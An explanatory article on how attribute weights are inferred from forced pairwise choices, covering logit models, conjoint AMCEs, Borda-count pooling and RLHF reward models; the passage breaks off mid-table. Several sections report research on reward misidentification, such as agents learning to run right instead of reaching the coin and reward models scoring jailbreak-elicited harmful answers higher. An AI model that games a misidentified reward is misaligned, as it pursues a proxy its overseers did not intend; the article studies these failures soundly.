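# Misattributed attribute weights when values are inferred from forced pairwise choices

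## How attribute weights are inferred from forced choices

A forced choice question presents two options, and the respondent must pick one but doesn't have to give a reason. Market researchers put such questions to shoppers, political scientists to voters, and AI companies to the people who rate chatbot answers. An analyst then looks at which features, or attributes, of the options went along with the picks, and gives each attribute a weight for how strongly it moves choices. Readers commonly take these weights as a measure of what the respondents value.

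Many people find it easier to choose the better of two things than to score either one. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) add in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* that respondents who weigh several attributes at once may worry less that a researcher will trace their choice to a sensitive one, such as a candidate's sex. But the weights are inferred from these choices, so they depend on which pairs the respondents saw and on what the analyst assumed about how people choose.

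### From a pick to a weight

Suppose a renter must choose between two flats. Flat 1 costs $1,200 a month and is 20 minutes from work. Flat 2 costs $1,000 a month and is 40 minutes from work. Rent and commute are the attributes, and the full description of one flat is its profile. The renter picks Flat 1. The analyst records that Flat 1 costs $200 more and is 20 minutes closer, and codes the choice as 1. If the renter had picked Flat 2, the code would be 0. The analyst does not record whether the renter hesitated.

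Getting from such records to weights takes a theory of choice, and the usual one is the random utility model. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility U that a person gets from an option into a part V, which the researcher knows up to some weights, and a part ε, which the researcher treats as random:

U = V + ε

The person picks whichever option has the higher U. In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum of the attributes, w·x. For a flat, this is the rent weight times the rent plus the commute weight times the commute. The random part covers everything the analyst did not record, such as the person's mood or the colour of the kitchen.

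The renter therefore picks Flat 1 when V1 + ε1 exceeds V2 + ε2, or in other words when ε2 − ε1 is smaller than V1 − V2. The chance of that depends only on how the difference between the two random parts behaves. Logit models assume that each random part is an independent draw from an extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws, as lecture slides by Bierlaire, in *Binary choice*, set out, follows the logistic distribution, which falls below any value t with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Putting V1 − V2 in place of t gives the formula on which nearly everything else here rests:

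P(pick 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(x1 − x2)))

Statisticians also know this two-option logit as the Bradley-Terry model, especially where each option carries one overall score and no list of attributes. The log odds of a pick equal the difference between the two scores. (The size of the weights also reflects how consistently people choose, which econometricians call scale.)

Suppose the weight on rent is −0.6 per $100 and the weight on commuting is −0.9 per ten minutes. Flat 1 costs $200 more and has a commute 20 minutes shorter, so the score difference is (−0.6 × 2) + (−0.9 × −2) = 0.6, and the chance that a renter picks Flat 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

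An analyst has to infer the weights from the choices. Suppose 1,000 renters see the pair and 646 pick Flat 1. The log odds are then ln(646/354), about 0.6, and any two weights that produce a score difference of 0.6 fit perfectly. A rent weight of −0.6 and a commute weight of −0.9 fit, but so do 0 and −0.3, which would describe renters who ignore rent, and +0.3 and 0, which would describe renters who enjoy paying more. One comparison isn't enough to choose among these, so the analyst adds a second pair of flats with equal commutes and a $200 difference in rent. If 231 of the 1,000 renters pick the more expensive flat, the log odds are about −1.2, so the rent weight must be −0.6 and the commute weight −0.9. These renters therefore value saving ten minutes of travel at $150 a month.

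Real studies have many more pairs than weights, and no set of weights reproduces every observed share exactly. The analyst therefore uses a computer to find the weights that make the full set of recorded picks most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

### Conjoint experiments and the AMCE

The renters' weights could be inferred because someone chose a helpful additional pair. A conjoint experiment instead draws the level of each attribute at random for every profile. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), asked 311 Americans to choose between two hypothetical presidential candidates, six times each. Each candidate had eight attributes, including religion, profession, income, age and military service, and a computer drew the level of each attribute independently of the others. The design allows 186,624 different candidates, and respondents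 evaluated 3,466 profiles.

So few profiles are enough because the analyst compares candidates on one attribute at a time. The computer drew income without regard to religion or age, so the rich and poor candidates, as groups, are similar in every other listed attribute, apart from chance differences. A difference in how often respondents picked the two groups is therefore the effect of showing a high income rather than a low one. That effect may still include what respondents inferred from a high income about attributes missing from the table, a problem that Bansak and colleagues call masking.

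Hainmueller and colleagues named the quantity that this comparison estimates the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in a profile's chance of winning the pick when one attribute changes level. In their own illustration, one takes a rich candidate and a particular opponent, works out the chance that respondents pick the rich candidate, does the same for a poor but otherwise identical candidate against the same opponent, and subtracts. One then repeats this for every other combination of attributes and averages the differences, weighting each combination by how often the design produces it. With independent randomisation, the whole calculation collapses to a difference between two proportions:

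AMCE of rich versus poor = P(pick | rich) − P(pick | poor)

This holds if the order of the two profiles makes no difference and earlier questions do not change later answers. Bansak and colleagues surveyed 503 Americans about possible Democratic candidates for 2020. Describing a candidate as straight instead of gay made respondents about 4 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate.

The flats example shows how an AMCE relates to a logit weight. Suppose a survey assigns each flat a rent of $1,000 or $1,200 and a commute of 20 or 40 minutes, independently and with equal probability, and renters choose according to the weights above. When paired with a random flat from the same four types, each type is chosen at the following rate:

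| Flat | Average chance of a pick |
|---|---|
| $1,000, 20 minutes | 77% |
| $1,200, 20 minutes | 56% |
| $1,000, 40 minutes | 44% |
| $1,200, 40 minutes | 23% |

Flats with the short commute are chosen about 66% of the time and flats with the long one about 34%, so the AMCE of the shorter commute is 33 percentage points. The AMCE of the lower rent is 21 points. The logit weight describes a change in utility, while the AMCE describes a change in the chance of being chosen, and the AMCE would be different if the survey offered a different mix of flats.

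The AMCE has a large advantage over a logit weight because estimating it requires no theory of how people decide. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that analyses based on a behavioural model are valid only if that model is true. However, an AMCE averages over everybody and counts strong feelings for more than weak ones, much as a Borda score does in an election. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of how job applicants view AI hiring, warns that an AMCE can therefore even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Some researchers report both measures. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which used language models as respondents, gives AMCEs for each hotel attribute alongside conditional logit coefficients.

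### Where the methods came from

Random utility began in the psychology laboratory. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noted that one observer, comparing the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions, gives different answers. He assumed that the impression each object makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he calculated the distance between two typical values from how often one object was chosen over the other. His law was for comparisons in which the observer is not allowed to answer "equal".

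Researchers in a different line of work have studied when preferences among options with several attributes can be broken down into separate scales that add up. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* traces this question to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964. In the early 1970s, marketing researchers adopted the word "conjoint" for surveys about hypothetical products.

Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, without mentioning random utility. Train credits Marley with showing that extreme value errors lead to the formula, and McFadden with proving the converse, that the formula implies such errors. McFadden also put the formula to practical use. According to Access Magazine, he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to predict how individual travellers would respond to a change in bus routes or waiting times, which the transport models of 1970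 could not do. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto brought conjoint analysis into political science, using its surveys without requiring a utility model.

### Reward models use the same likelihood

AI developers fit McFadden's kind of model too, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two outputs of an AI system, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score outputs, and developers then train another model to produce outputs with high scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They scored each clip by summing its predicted rewards and used the Bradley-Terry model to relate the scores to people's judgments. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons per task were enough for training.

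For a chatbot with prompt x and two answers, a and b, the formula reads:

P(rater prefers a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

Training adjusts the scoring function r to make the raters' recorded preferences as probable as possible. The model is the renters' equation with r in place of the weighted sum, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the training objective as maximum likelihood for a choice model. As with the flats, only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction.

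A reward model scores the whole text, without a list of attributes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long row of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and a reward model can then be a weighted sum of those numbers. If the numbers stay fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two rows. But the numbers carry no labels such as "accuracy" or "length", and developers usually adjust the whole network during training, so the numbers change along with the weights.

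Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources because political positions change. The user preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. A reward model cannot infer from a single comparison which of these differences led to the preference.

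An analyst can try to estimate the effects of attributes from comparisons that were not designed to vary them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) defines a version of the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for such data, as the effect of switching on one feature of an answer, such as creativity or length, while the others stay the same. The estimate requires comparisons that cover enough combinations of features, but nobody has randomised the features to ensure this.

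### Misattributed weights

A weight is misattributed when the analyst credits it to an attribute or value but something else produced the choices. A model with misattributed weights can still predict accurately. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, McFadden's team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. The retrospective in Access Magazine calls the team "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. The errors apparently offset each other in the total, but that would not have helped a planner who used the walking weight to decide where to build station car parks.

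Inferred weights go wrong in four main ways. One is that attributes may vary together, so the choices don't show which attribute matters. If every candlelit restaurant in town is also quiet, a diner who always chooses candlelit restaurants may be choosing them for the quiet. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the same problem in CoinRun, a video game for training AI agents, where the coin is always to the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of to reach the coin.

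Respondents may have no preference between the options, in which case the fitted model assigns weight to whatever attribute decided their choice. If someone who cannot taste any difference between two bottled waters picks the one with the blue label, the model assigns weight to blue labels. The dispute over the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, is partly about this problem.

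Pooling choices from people with different preferences can produce a weight that describes none of them. If half an office wants the window open and half wants it shut, the pooled weight on fresh air will be close to zero, and the office will seem indifferent. Thurstone recognized this problem and limited the use of his law of comparative judgment on groups to those not "split in some curious way with prejudices".

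The choice model may also be wrong. A shopper who rejects every phone above $500 and then picks the one with the best camera isn't trading money against picture quality, but a weighted-sum model will still assign a dollar value to the camera. Inattention has a similar effect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) observes that the standard fit treats each label as a considered judgment, when the rater may have taken in only part of what was shown.

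Plain noise has a different effect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 renters toss a coin on both pairs instead of choosing. Or suppose those 200 have no interest in either flat and click on the smaller rent because it is the first number on the screen. In this second case, they never pick the more expensive flat, so the number of renters who pick it falls from 646 to about 517 on the first pair and from 231 to about 185 on the second. The analyst cannot tell them from renters who care a great deal about rent. Refitting the two weights gives the following.

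| What the renters do | Weight per $100 of rent | Weight per ten minutes | Rent worth ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose as before | −0.60 | −0.90 | $150 |
| 200 toss a coin | −0.46 | −0.70 | $152 |
| 200 click on the smaller rent | −0.74 | −0.77 | $104 |

Respondents who choose by coin toss shrink both estimated weights by about a quarter and leave the trade-off between rent and commute almost unchanged. Those who just pick the lower rent make rent look more important and the commute less so, though no renter's opinion of either has changed. Bansak and colleagues report a real case that resembles the coin-tossing. When researchers described profiles in a paragraph instead of a table, the estimated effects moved towards zero but kept their direction, probably because respondents paid less attention.

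In a small sample, noise can still produce estimates that are exaggerated or even have the wrong sign, as Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*. Collecting more answers fixes that problem, but it only narrows the margin of error around a misattributed weight without correcting it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) showed this on three benchmark tasks. Even with large amounts of preference data, agents that pursued the learned rewards behaved badly, although those rewards accurately predicted unseen comparisons.

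## Decide what the weight is supposed to measure

We can judge whether a weight is wrong only if we know what the analyst wanted it to measure, which researchers call the estimand. The same set of forced choices can be used to estimate several. Suppose a survey asks people to choose between political candidates, some of them women. A party looking for a nominee wants to know how many votes a woman would gain or lose compared with a man. A sociologist may want to know how many voters prefer women, and a campaign manager how strongly each voter does, because a strong preference is harder to outweigh. These numbers can differ in size and even in sign, so "the effect of gender" is too vague to estimate until the analyst chooses one of them.

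### An AMCE can point away from the majority

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an attribute can have a positive AMCE even when most people want the opposite and every respondent chooses rationally. Most conjoint studies in political science report the AMCE, and researchers often misread a positive value as a sign that most people like the attribute.

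In *Conjoint Controversy*, Imai (2020) presented their toy example to a conference of political methodologists. It has five voters, who rank four candidates as follows.

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| Second | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| Third | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| Last | Democratic woman | Republican man |

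Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, whichever the party. Men also win three of the four contests against women, each by three votes to two, but in the fourth all five voters prefer the Republican woman to the Democratic man. Over all six contests, including the two between candidates of the same sex, women get 16 votes and men get 14. A man therefore gets 47% of the votes in an average contest and a woman 53%, so the AMCE of being a man is about −7 percentage points.

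The minority prevails because it cares more about the candidates' sex. Voters 4 and 5 rank both women above both men. The other three look at party first, and sex decides their vote only when the candidates share a party.

### The case for counting intensity

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom had introduced the AMCE in 2014, defended it but accepted the arithmetic. As Imai told the conference, the two sides agree on what an AMCE is but disagree about whether it is useful for studying elections.

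The defenders point out that real candidates differ in many ways at once. A voter almost never chooses between two people who are identical except for their sex, so other differences will often outweigh a mild preference for men. Their example is handedness. Most people are right-handed, so if every voter preferred the candidate with the same dominant hand, other things being equal, an enormous majority would prefer right-handed candidates, and that majority might be larger than the one behind any policy. Yet handedness would decide hardly any votes, and its AMCE would be close to zero.

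On this view, the AMCE measures an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. This holds whatever form voters' preferences take, provided the survey has the same mix of voters and candidates as the election. It also suits what election researchers usually study. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% used vote shares or individual votes as a key outcome.

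The AMCE measures the effect of changing a line in a candidate's description, which can differ from the effect of changing a real candidate. Humphreys (2025) explains why in *Survey experiments*, and a variation on one of his examples shows the difference. Suppose voters care only about whether a politician is corrupt, and holding power makes politicians corrupt. A conjoint experiment sets power and corruption separately, so describing a candidate as powerful changes no votes, and the AMCE of power is zero. But a real politician who gained power would become corrupt and lose votes. The two effects would differ even if respondents reacted to the descriptions exactly as voters react to candidates.

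### How ranks become an AMCE

Bansak and colleagues also give an example with three types of voter and three yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the attributes are whether a candidate is a lawyer, has held office and supports a new bypass, which makes eight possible candidates. Ann wants a lawyer above all, then someone who has held office, then a supporter of the bypass. Ben wants a supporter of the bypass above all, then someone who has held office, and lastly a non-lawyer. Cleo agrees with Ben except that she opposes the bypass as strongly as he supports it.

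Ann ranks the four lawyers first to fourth, so their average rank is 2.5, and the other candidates average 6.5. Ben and Cleo place each lawyer directly below the otherwise identical non-lawyer, so the non-lawyers rank first, third, fifth and seventh and average 4, while the lawyers average 5.

Now let each candidate face an opponent drawn at random from all eight, and let a voter who faces two identical candidates pick either with equal probability. A candidate in place r beats the 8 − r candidates below and draws with an identical one, so

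P(pick) = (8 − r + 0.5)/8

Each place in the ranking is therefore worth an eighth, or 12.5 percentage points.

| Voter | Average rank, lawyers | Average rank, non-lawyers | Effect of being a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.5 | 6.5 | +50 points |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | −12.5 points |
| Cleo | 5 | 4 | −12.5 points |
| Average (the AMCE) | 4.17 | 4.83 | +8.3 points |

Two of the three voters prefer candidates who aren't lawyers, but being a lawyer raises a candidate's vote share by about 8 points. The calculation is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Abramson and colleagues proved that the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores when the attributes are independent and all levels are equally likely. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to other distributions, as long as the survey draws the two profiles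 in a pair independently of each other.

"Intensity" here means only how far an attribute moves a candidate in a person's ranking. Ann counts for more because being a lawyer moves a candidate four places on her list and only one on Ben's. The ranks don't measure how much she would suffer under a non-lawyer.

In this case, the AMCE is a good guide for a party that wants votes. There are 16 ways to pair a lawyer with a non-lawyer, and the lawyer wins a majority in ten of them. Whenever the two candidates disagree about the bypass, Ben and Cleo vote for opposite candidates and Ann decides. But the attribute that gets more votes doesn't always win more contests. In the example with five voters, men won most contests against women while getting fewer votes overall. A party that cares only about winning needs to estimate the probability of winning rather than the AMCE.

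### Counting the people who prefer an attribute

A researcher who wants to know how many people prefer non-lawyers might try to work out each respondent's preference and count the results. Bansak and colleagues concluded that this isn't feasible with conjoint data of the usual size, because each person answers too few questions.

Ben, for example, picks the lawyer in 6 of the 16 pairings, because the lawyer often has the better position on the bypass or more experience. Suppose he answers five questions in which exactly one candidate is a lawyer and the other attributes are drawn at random. He has about a 28% chance of picking the lawyer at least three times and so being mistaken for someone who prefers lawyers. Cleo's chance is the same, while Ann's answers always reveal her preference. In a survey of 1,000 Anns, 1,000 Bens and 1,000 Cleos, this method would classify 52% as preferring lawyers,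 when the true share is a third. Recruiting more respondents would only make the researcher more confident in the 52%. Asking each person more questions would help, as would asking directly whether they would rather have a lawyer.

The probability of winning is easier to estimate, since it depends on how the whole electorate votes in each contest and the analyst can pool everyone's answers. Estimating it still requires a model, because eight yes-or-no attributes allow more than 16,000 possible contests between a woman and a man. If 1,000 respondents answered 20 questions each, there would be only slightly more than one vote per contest.

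Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten, in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, argue that many of the disputed questions require data on individuals. Because each person gives only a few answers, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, also use the answers of similar people. They place a neural network inside the logit model. The network takes a respondent's characteristics, such as party, age and education, and produces a full set of attribute weights for that respondent.

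They applied the method to an earlier experiment on candidate choice, in which the average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero. They estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates. The average effect of describing a candidate as empathetic was also close to zero, but for a different reason. Democrats rewarded empathy and Republicans penalised it, so the two effects cancelled out. Someone who saw only the AMCEs would have concluded that voters were indifferent to both attributes.

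These estimates rest on assumptions that an AMCE doesn't need. The model adds up the weights of the separate attributes, so it misses a voter who values experience only in older candidates, unless the analyst adds a term for that combination. It also depends on the survey having recorded the respondent characteristics that correlate with preferences. In all three studies that Acharya and colleagues reanalysed, the AMCEs implied by their model closely matched the ordinary ones. In an experiment on tax plans, the preferences they inferred also correlated well with the ideal tax rates that respondents had stated separately, which were not used to fit the model.

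The share of people with a positive weight needs more caution. According to *Estimands*, a chapter of the manual for the method's software, the estimated weights vary less between people than the true ones do when each person answers few questions. If the average weight is slightly positive, this reduced variation makes the estimated share too high. *Estimands* advises comparing the result with a version that leaves out the adjustment that reduces the variation, and reporting only population averages if the conclusion changes.

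### Preferences and the make-up of the pairs

The defence of the AMCE works best for someone who wants to explain votes. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (Ganter 2021) argues that most people who use the AMCE want to describe preferences. In the paper's supplement, Ganter classified 61 forced-choice conjoint articles from six political science journals. Fifty-two asked about preferences, nine combined that aim with an interest in election outcomes, and none asked only about what gets a profile selected. Yet 59 of the 61 used AMCEs or quantities derived from them. These counts don't contradict the finding that most articles on voting study vote shares, because that finding covered election research in general.

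Ganter objects that the AMCE mixes preferences with "compositional effects", which depend on which profiles are paired. One such effect comes from pairs in which both profiles have the same level of the attribute. If both candidates are women, gender cannot affect the choice, but the pair still enters the average.

Suppose everyone always picks the profile with the better level of some attribute. If the attribute has two equally common levels, half of all pairs are tied on it. Profiles with the better level win 75% of the time, those with the worse level win 25%, and the AMCE is 50 points. If the attribute has ten equally common levels, only a tenth of pairs are tied, and the AMCE of the best level compared with the worst is 90 points. In both cases, the attribute determines every choice between profiles that differ on it. Ranking attributes by AMCE size could therefore put profession above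 gender merely because the survey listed more professions than genders.

Ganter proposes the average component preference (ACP), which leaves out the tied pairs. For a level t and another level t′ of the same attribute, one takes the share of direct comparisons in which people pick the profile with t, and subtracts one half. Zero means that people are indifferent between the levels on average. The ACP of t is the average of these differences over the levels it meets, with weights w that add up to one:

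ACP(t) = Σ w(t′) × [P(pick t over t′) − 0.5]

In the example above, the best level has an ACP of +0.5 whether the attribute has two levels or ten.

This removes the effect of ties, but the ACP still averages over people. When a lawyer faces a non-lawyer, Ann always picks the lawyer, and Ben and Cleo each do so 37.5% of the time. The average is 58.3%, which gives lawyers an ACP of +0.083. This equals their AMCE and is positive even though two of the three voters prefer non-lawyers, so the change does not address Abramson and colleagues' worry about majorities.

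### Comparing groups of respondents

An AMCE compares a level with a reference level, which the analyst usually chooses for convenience. Researchers often estimate separate AMCEs for groups such as Democrats and Republicans and read the difference as a difference in preferences. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that the choice of reference level can change the size, sign and statistical significance of that difference.

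Suppose young and old voters choose between candidates who are lawyers, teachers or farmers, with each profession equally common. The table shows how often each group picks a candidate with a given profession.

| Profession | Young voters | Old voters |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 40% | 50% |
| Teacher | 55% | 55% |
| Farmer | 55% | 45% |

With lawyers as the reference, the AMCE of being a teacher is 15 points among the young and 5 among the old, so the young seem to favor teachers more. With farmers as the reference, it is zero among the young and 10 points among the old, so the old seem to favor teachers more. But both groups pick teachers equally often. They differ in how often they pick lawyers and farmers, and because the AMCE compares teachers with one of those jobs, that difference looks like a difference about teachers.

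The percentages in the table are marginal means, which Leeper and colleagues recommend for describing groups. A marginal mean is how often respondents pick profiles that have a given level, averaged over all the other attributes. It needs no reference level. In a forced choice between two profiles, the overall average is always 50%, so a marginal mean above 50% indicates that respondents pick profiles with that level more often than average. An AMCE is the difference between two marginal means from the same group.

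Marginal means share the AMCE's other properties. They include tied pairs, and they give more influence to people whose choices depend on the attribute. They are also relative, because choosing one profile means rejecting the other, so a group that dislikes all politicians still has marginal means that average 50%. Two groups with the same tastes can also have different marginal means if one chooses less consistently, which pulls its marginal means towards 50%.

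### Reward models and the Borda count

A developer who trains a reward model on many people's comparisons faces the same question about how to combine them, and usually hasn't chosen an answer. The standard fit doesn't use information about which rater made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the model, which can include the rater's identity, income or mood.

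They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks the options by their Borda count, which is each option's average chance of winning against the others. The theorem assumes a finite set of options, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited data, and a model that can give any score to any option. It doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The reason lies in how maximum likelihood sets the scores. Write s(a) for the score of option a. At the best fit, the following holds for every option a, with both sums running over all the other options c:

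Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(c)))) = Σ P(people pick a over c)

The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a if it meets each other option once, and the right side is the number it would actually expect to win. Suppose option a wins more often than option b in reality, but the model gives a the same score as b or a lower one. The model would then predict no more wins for a than for b against every third option, and at best an even contest between the two. Its predicted total for a could not exceed its total for b, yet the totals have to match the real ones, and a's real total is higher. So a must have the higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

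If Ann, Ben and Cleo were the raters and the eight candidates were the options, the reward model would score the lawyer who has held office and supports the bypass highest. Developers who trained another model to find the highest-scoring option would get that candidate, even though Ben and Cleo, two thirds of the raters, would both prefer the same candidate without the law degree. Pooling the raters' ranks produces Ann's first choice, although nobody decided that her view should prevail.

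Pooling can also work against people who have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from high-income families. The raters compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most raters find the information a slight nuisance, while a minority may need it to afford college. Suppose 80% prefer to leave it out. With only two answers, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote, and the answer with the grant information scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, lower. The gap would be the same whether the grant was worth $200 or $20,000 to the students who need it.

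An average of everyone's utility would favour the grant information. The fitted scores rank options by average utility when individual departures from the average are independent, follow the same distribution for every option, and meet a mild condition on their shape. The Pell Grant answer breaks the same-distribution condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovering it would be possible if people could accurately rate how much they value each option.

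The theorem describes an ideal case. Chatbot raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so the pairs aren't a random draw from all answers, and a neural network cannot adjust each answer's score separately. Still, pooling visibly affects real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of a safe answer and a harmful one that a trick prompt had drawn out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%. Training on both gave 25.1%, which reflects a balance between the two aims that no rater had expressed.

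Their remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the figure to 13.4% in one version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The developer still has to decide how much weight each side of the disagreement should get.

### Which quantity answers which question

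The minimum numbers of questions per person in this table are rules of thumb from *Estimands*. They apply only if respondents' recorded characteristics explain a good part of the differences in their preferences.

| Question | Quantity | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a level change a profile's chance of selection or its vote share? | AMCE | Randomised attributes and a realistic mix of profiles |
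| How often does each group pick profiles with this level? | Marginal means | The same |
| How does a level do in direct comparison with the others? | Average component preference | Pairs that differ on the attribute |
| How likely is a candidate with this level to win? | Probability of winning | A model of how the electorate votes in each contest |
| How many people prefer this level? | Share preferring it | A direct question, or a model of individuals and at least five choices per person |
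| How strongly does each person prefer it? | Individual weights | A model of individuals and at least eight choices per person |
| Which option is best for people on average? | Average utility | Ratings of how much each option matters to each person |

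## Build pairs that keep attributes apart

If two attributes always change together across the pairs, no later analysis can separate their effects on the choices. Most design faults are milder versions of this problem.

### A missing attribute

Suppose a rater compares pairs of chatbot answers and cares only about accuracy. Accurate answers tend to be longer, and the analyst has recorded length but not accuracy. Write A for the difference in accuracy between the two answers and L for the difference in length, each scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. To keep the algebra simple, let the rater report y, how much better the first answer is, instead of only picking one:

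y = wA·A + wL·L + e

Here wA and wL are the true weights, and e is noise unrelated to either attribute. An analyst who fits y on length alone by least squares gets the slope Cov(L, y)/Var(L). Putting the formula for y into the covariance gives

slope = wL + wA × Cov(A, L)/Var(L) = wL + ρ·wA

where ρ is the correlation between the two differences. This rater has wA = 1 and wL = 0. If ρ is 0.5, the slope is 0.5, so length gets half of accuracy's weight although the rater ignores it. The sign can go wrong too. A rater who mildly dislikes long answers, with wL = −0.3, would appear to like them, with a weight of +0.2.

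A logit model fitted to forced choices behaves in much the same way, except that the unrecorded accuracy adds to the random part of utility. This makes the choices look less consistent and shrinks the weights. If accuracy's true logit weight is 1 and both differences are normally distributed, length gets a weight of about 0.45 instead of 0.5.

Two remedies follow from the formula. The analyst can record accuracy and add it to the model, which works as long as the two attributes aren't perfectly correlated. Or the designer can draw each attribute independently, which makes ρ zero and removes the unwanted term even if nobody records accuracy. Drawing attributes independently is easy when a profile is a table of attributes but much harder when it is prose, which is one reason answer length causes problems in reward models.

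The correlation that matters is between the attribute differences within pairs, and a designer can create it by accident. For example, flats might have one of two rents and one of two commutes, drawn independently. A designer might discard every pair in which one flat is both cheaper and closer, because the answer seems obvious. In the remaining pairs, the rent difference and the commute difference have a correlation of −1/3. If the designer also discards every pair in which one flat is at least as good on both attributes, the only pairs left set a cheap, distant flat against an expensive, close one, and two weights cannot be recovered from that single comparison.

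### A badly measured attribute

Suppose the analyst notices the gap and hires a grader to score accuracy. The grader's score is A* = A + u, where u is random error with a variance of 1, the same as accuracy's. The analyst now fits both attributes. The rater still cares only about accuracy, so y = A + e.

Least squares chooses the weight a on the accuracy score and the weight l on length so that the remaining errors correlate with neither. That requires

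a·Var(A*) + l·Cov(A*, L) = Cov(A*, y)

a·Cov(A*, L) + l·Var(L) = Cov(L, y)

The grader's errors double the variance of the accuracy score to 2 but leave the covariances alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between true accuracy and length, the equations become

2a + 0.5l = 1

0.5a + l = 0.5

The second equation gives l = 0.5 − 0.5a. Substituting this into the first gives 1.75a = 0.75, so a is 0.43 and l is 0.29. Length gets a substantial weight even though the analyst has "controlled for" accuracy and the rater doesn't care about length. This is because the grader is often wrong, so a long answer is further evidence of accuracy.

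For any error variance v and correlation ρ, the same algebra gives a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + v − ρ²) and l = ρv/(1 + v − ρ²). Averaging several graders with independent errors reduces v. The following results show the effect when ρ is 0.5.

| Accuracy score used in the model | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 16 graders | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Average of four graders | 0.75 | 0.13 |
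| One grader | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| None | – | 0.50 |

Leaving an attribute out is therefore the extreme case of measuring it badly.

Two graders are enough for a correction if their errors are independent, because the covariance between their scores then estimates the variance of true accuracy, which is 1. Replacing the 2 in the first equation with 1 recovers weights of 1 and 0. But if both graders mistake length for accuracy, their errors are correlated, and neither averaging nor this correction will remove the bias. Independent draws protect better here too. When ρ is zero, a single noisy grader still halves the weight on accuracy, but none of the lost weight goes to length.

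### Aliased attributes

Ten attributes with two levels each make 1,024 profiles, so a designer may use a fractional design, which shows only a chosen part of the full set. This risks aliasing, in which one attribute always matches a combination of others within the chosen part.

Suppose a restaurant tests set menus with three attributes. The main course (A) is fish (+1) or meat (−1), the wine (B) is white (+1) or red (−1), and dessert (C) is included (+1) or not (−1). Of the eight possible menus, the designer keeps the four in which C equals A times B. One diner wants only a wine that suits the food, meaning white with fish or red with meat, and doesn't care about dessert. The diner chooses once between each pair of the four menus, tossing a coin if the wine suits the food in both menus or in neither.

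| Main course (A) | Wine (B) | Dessert (C = A × B) | Chance of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish (+1) | White (+1) | Yes (+1) | 83% |
| Fish (+1) | Red (−1) | No (−1) | 17% |
| Meat (−1) | White (+1) | No (−1) | 17% |
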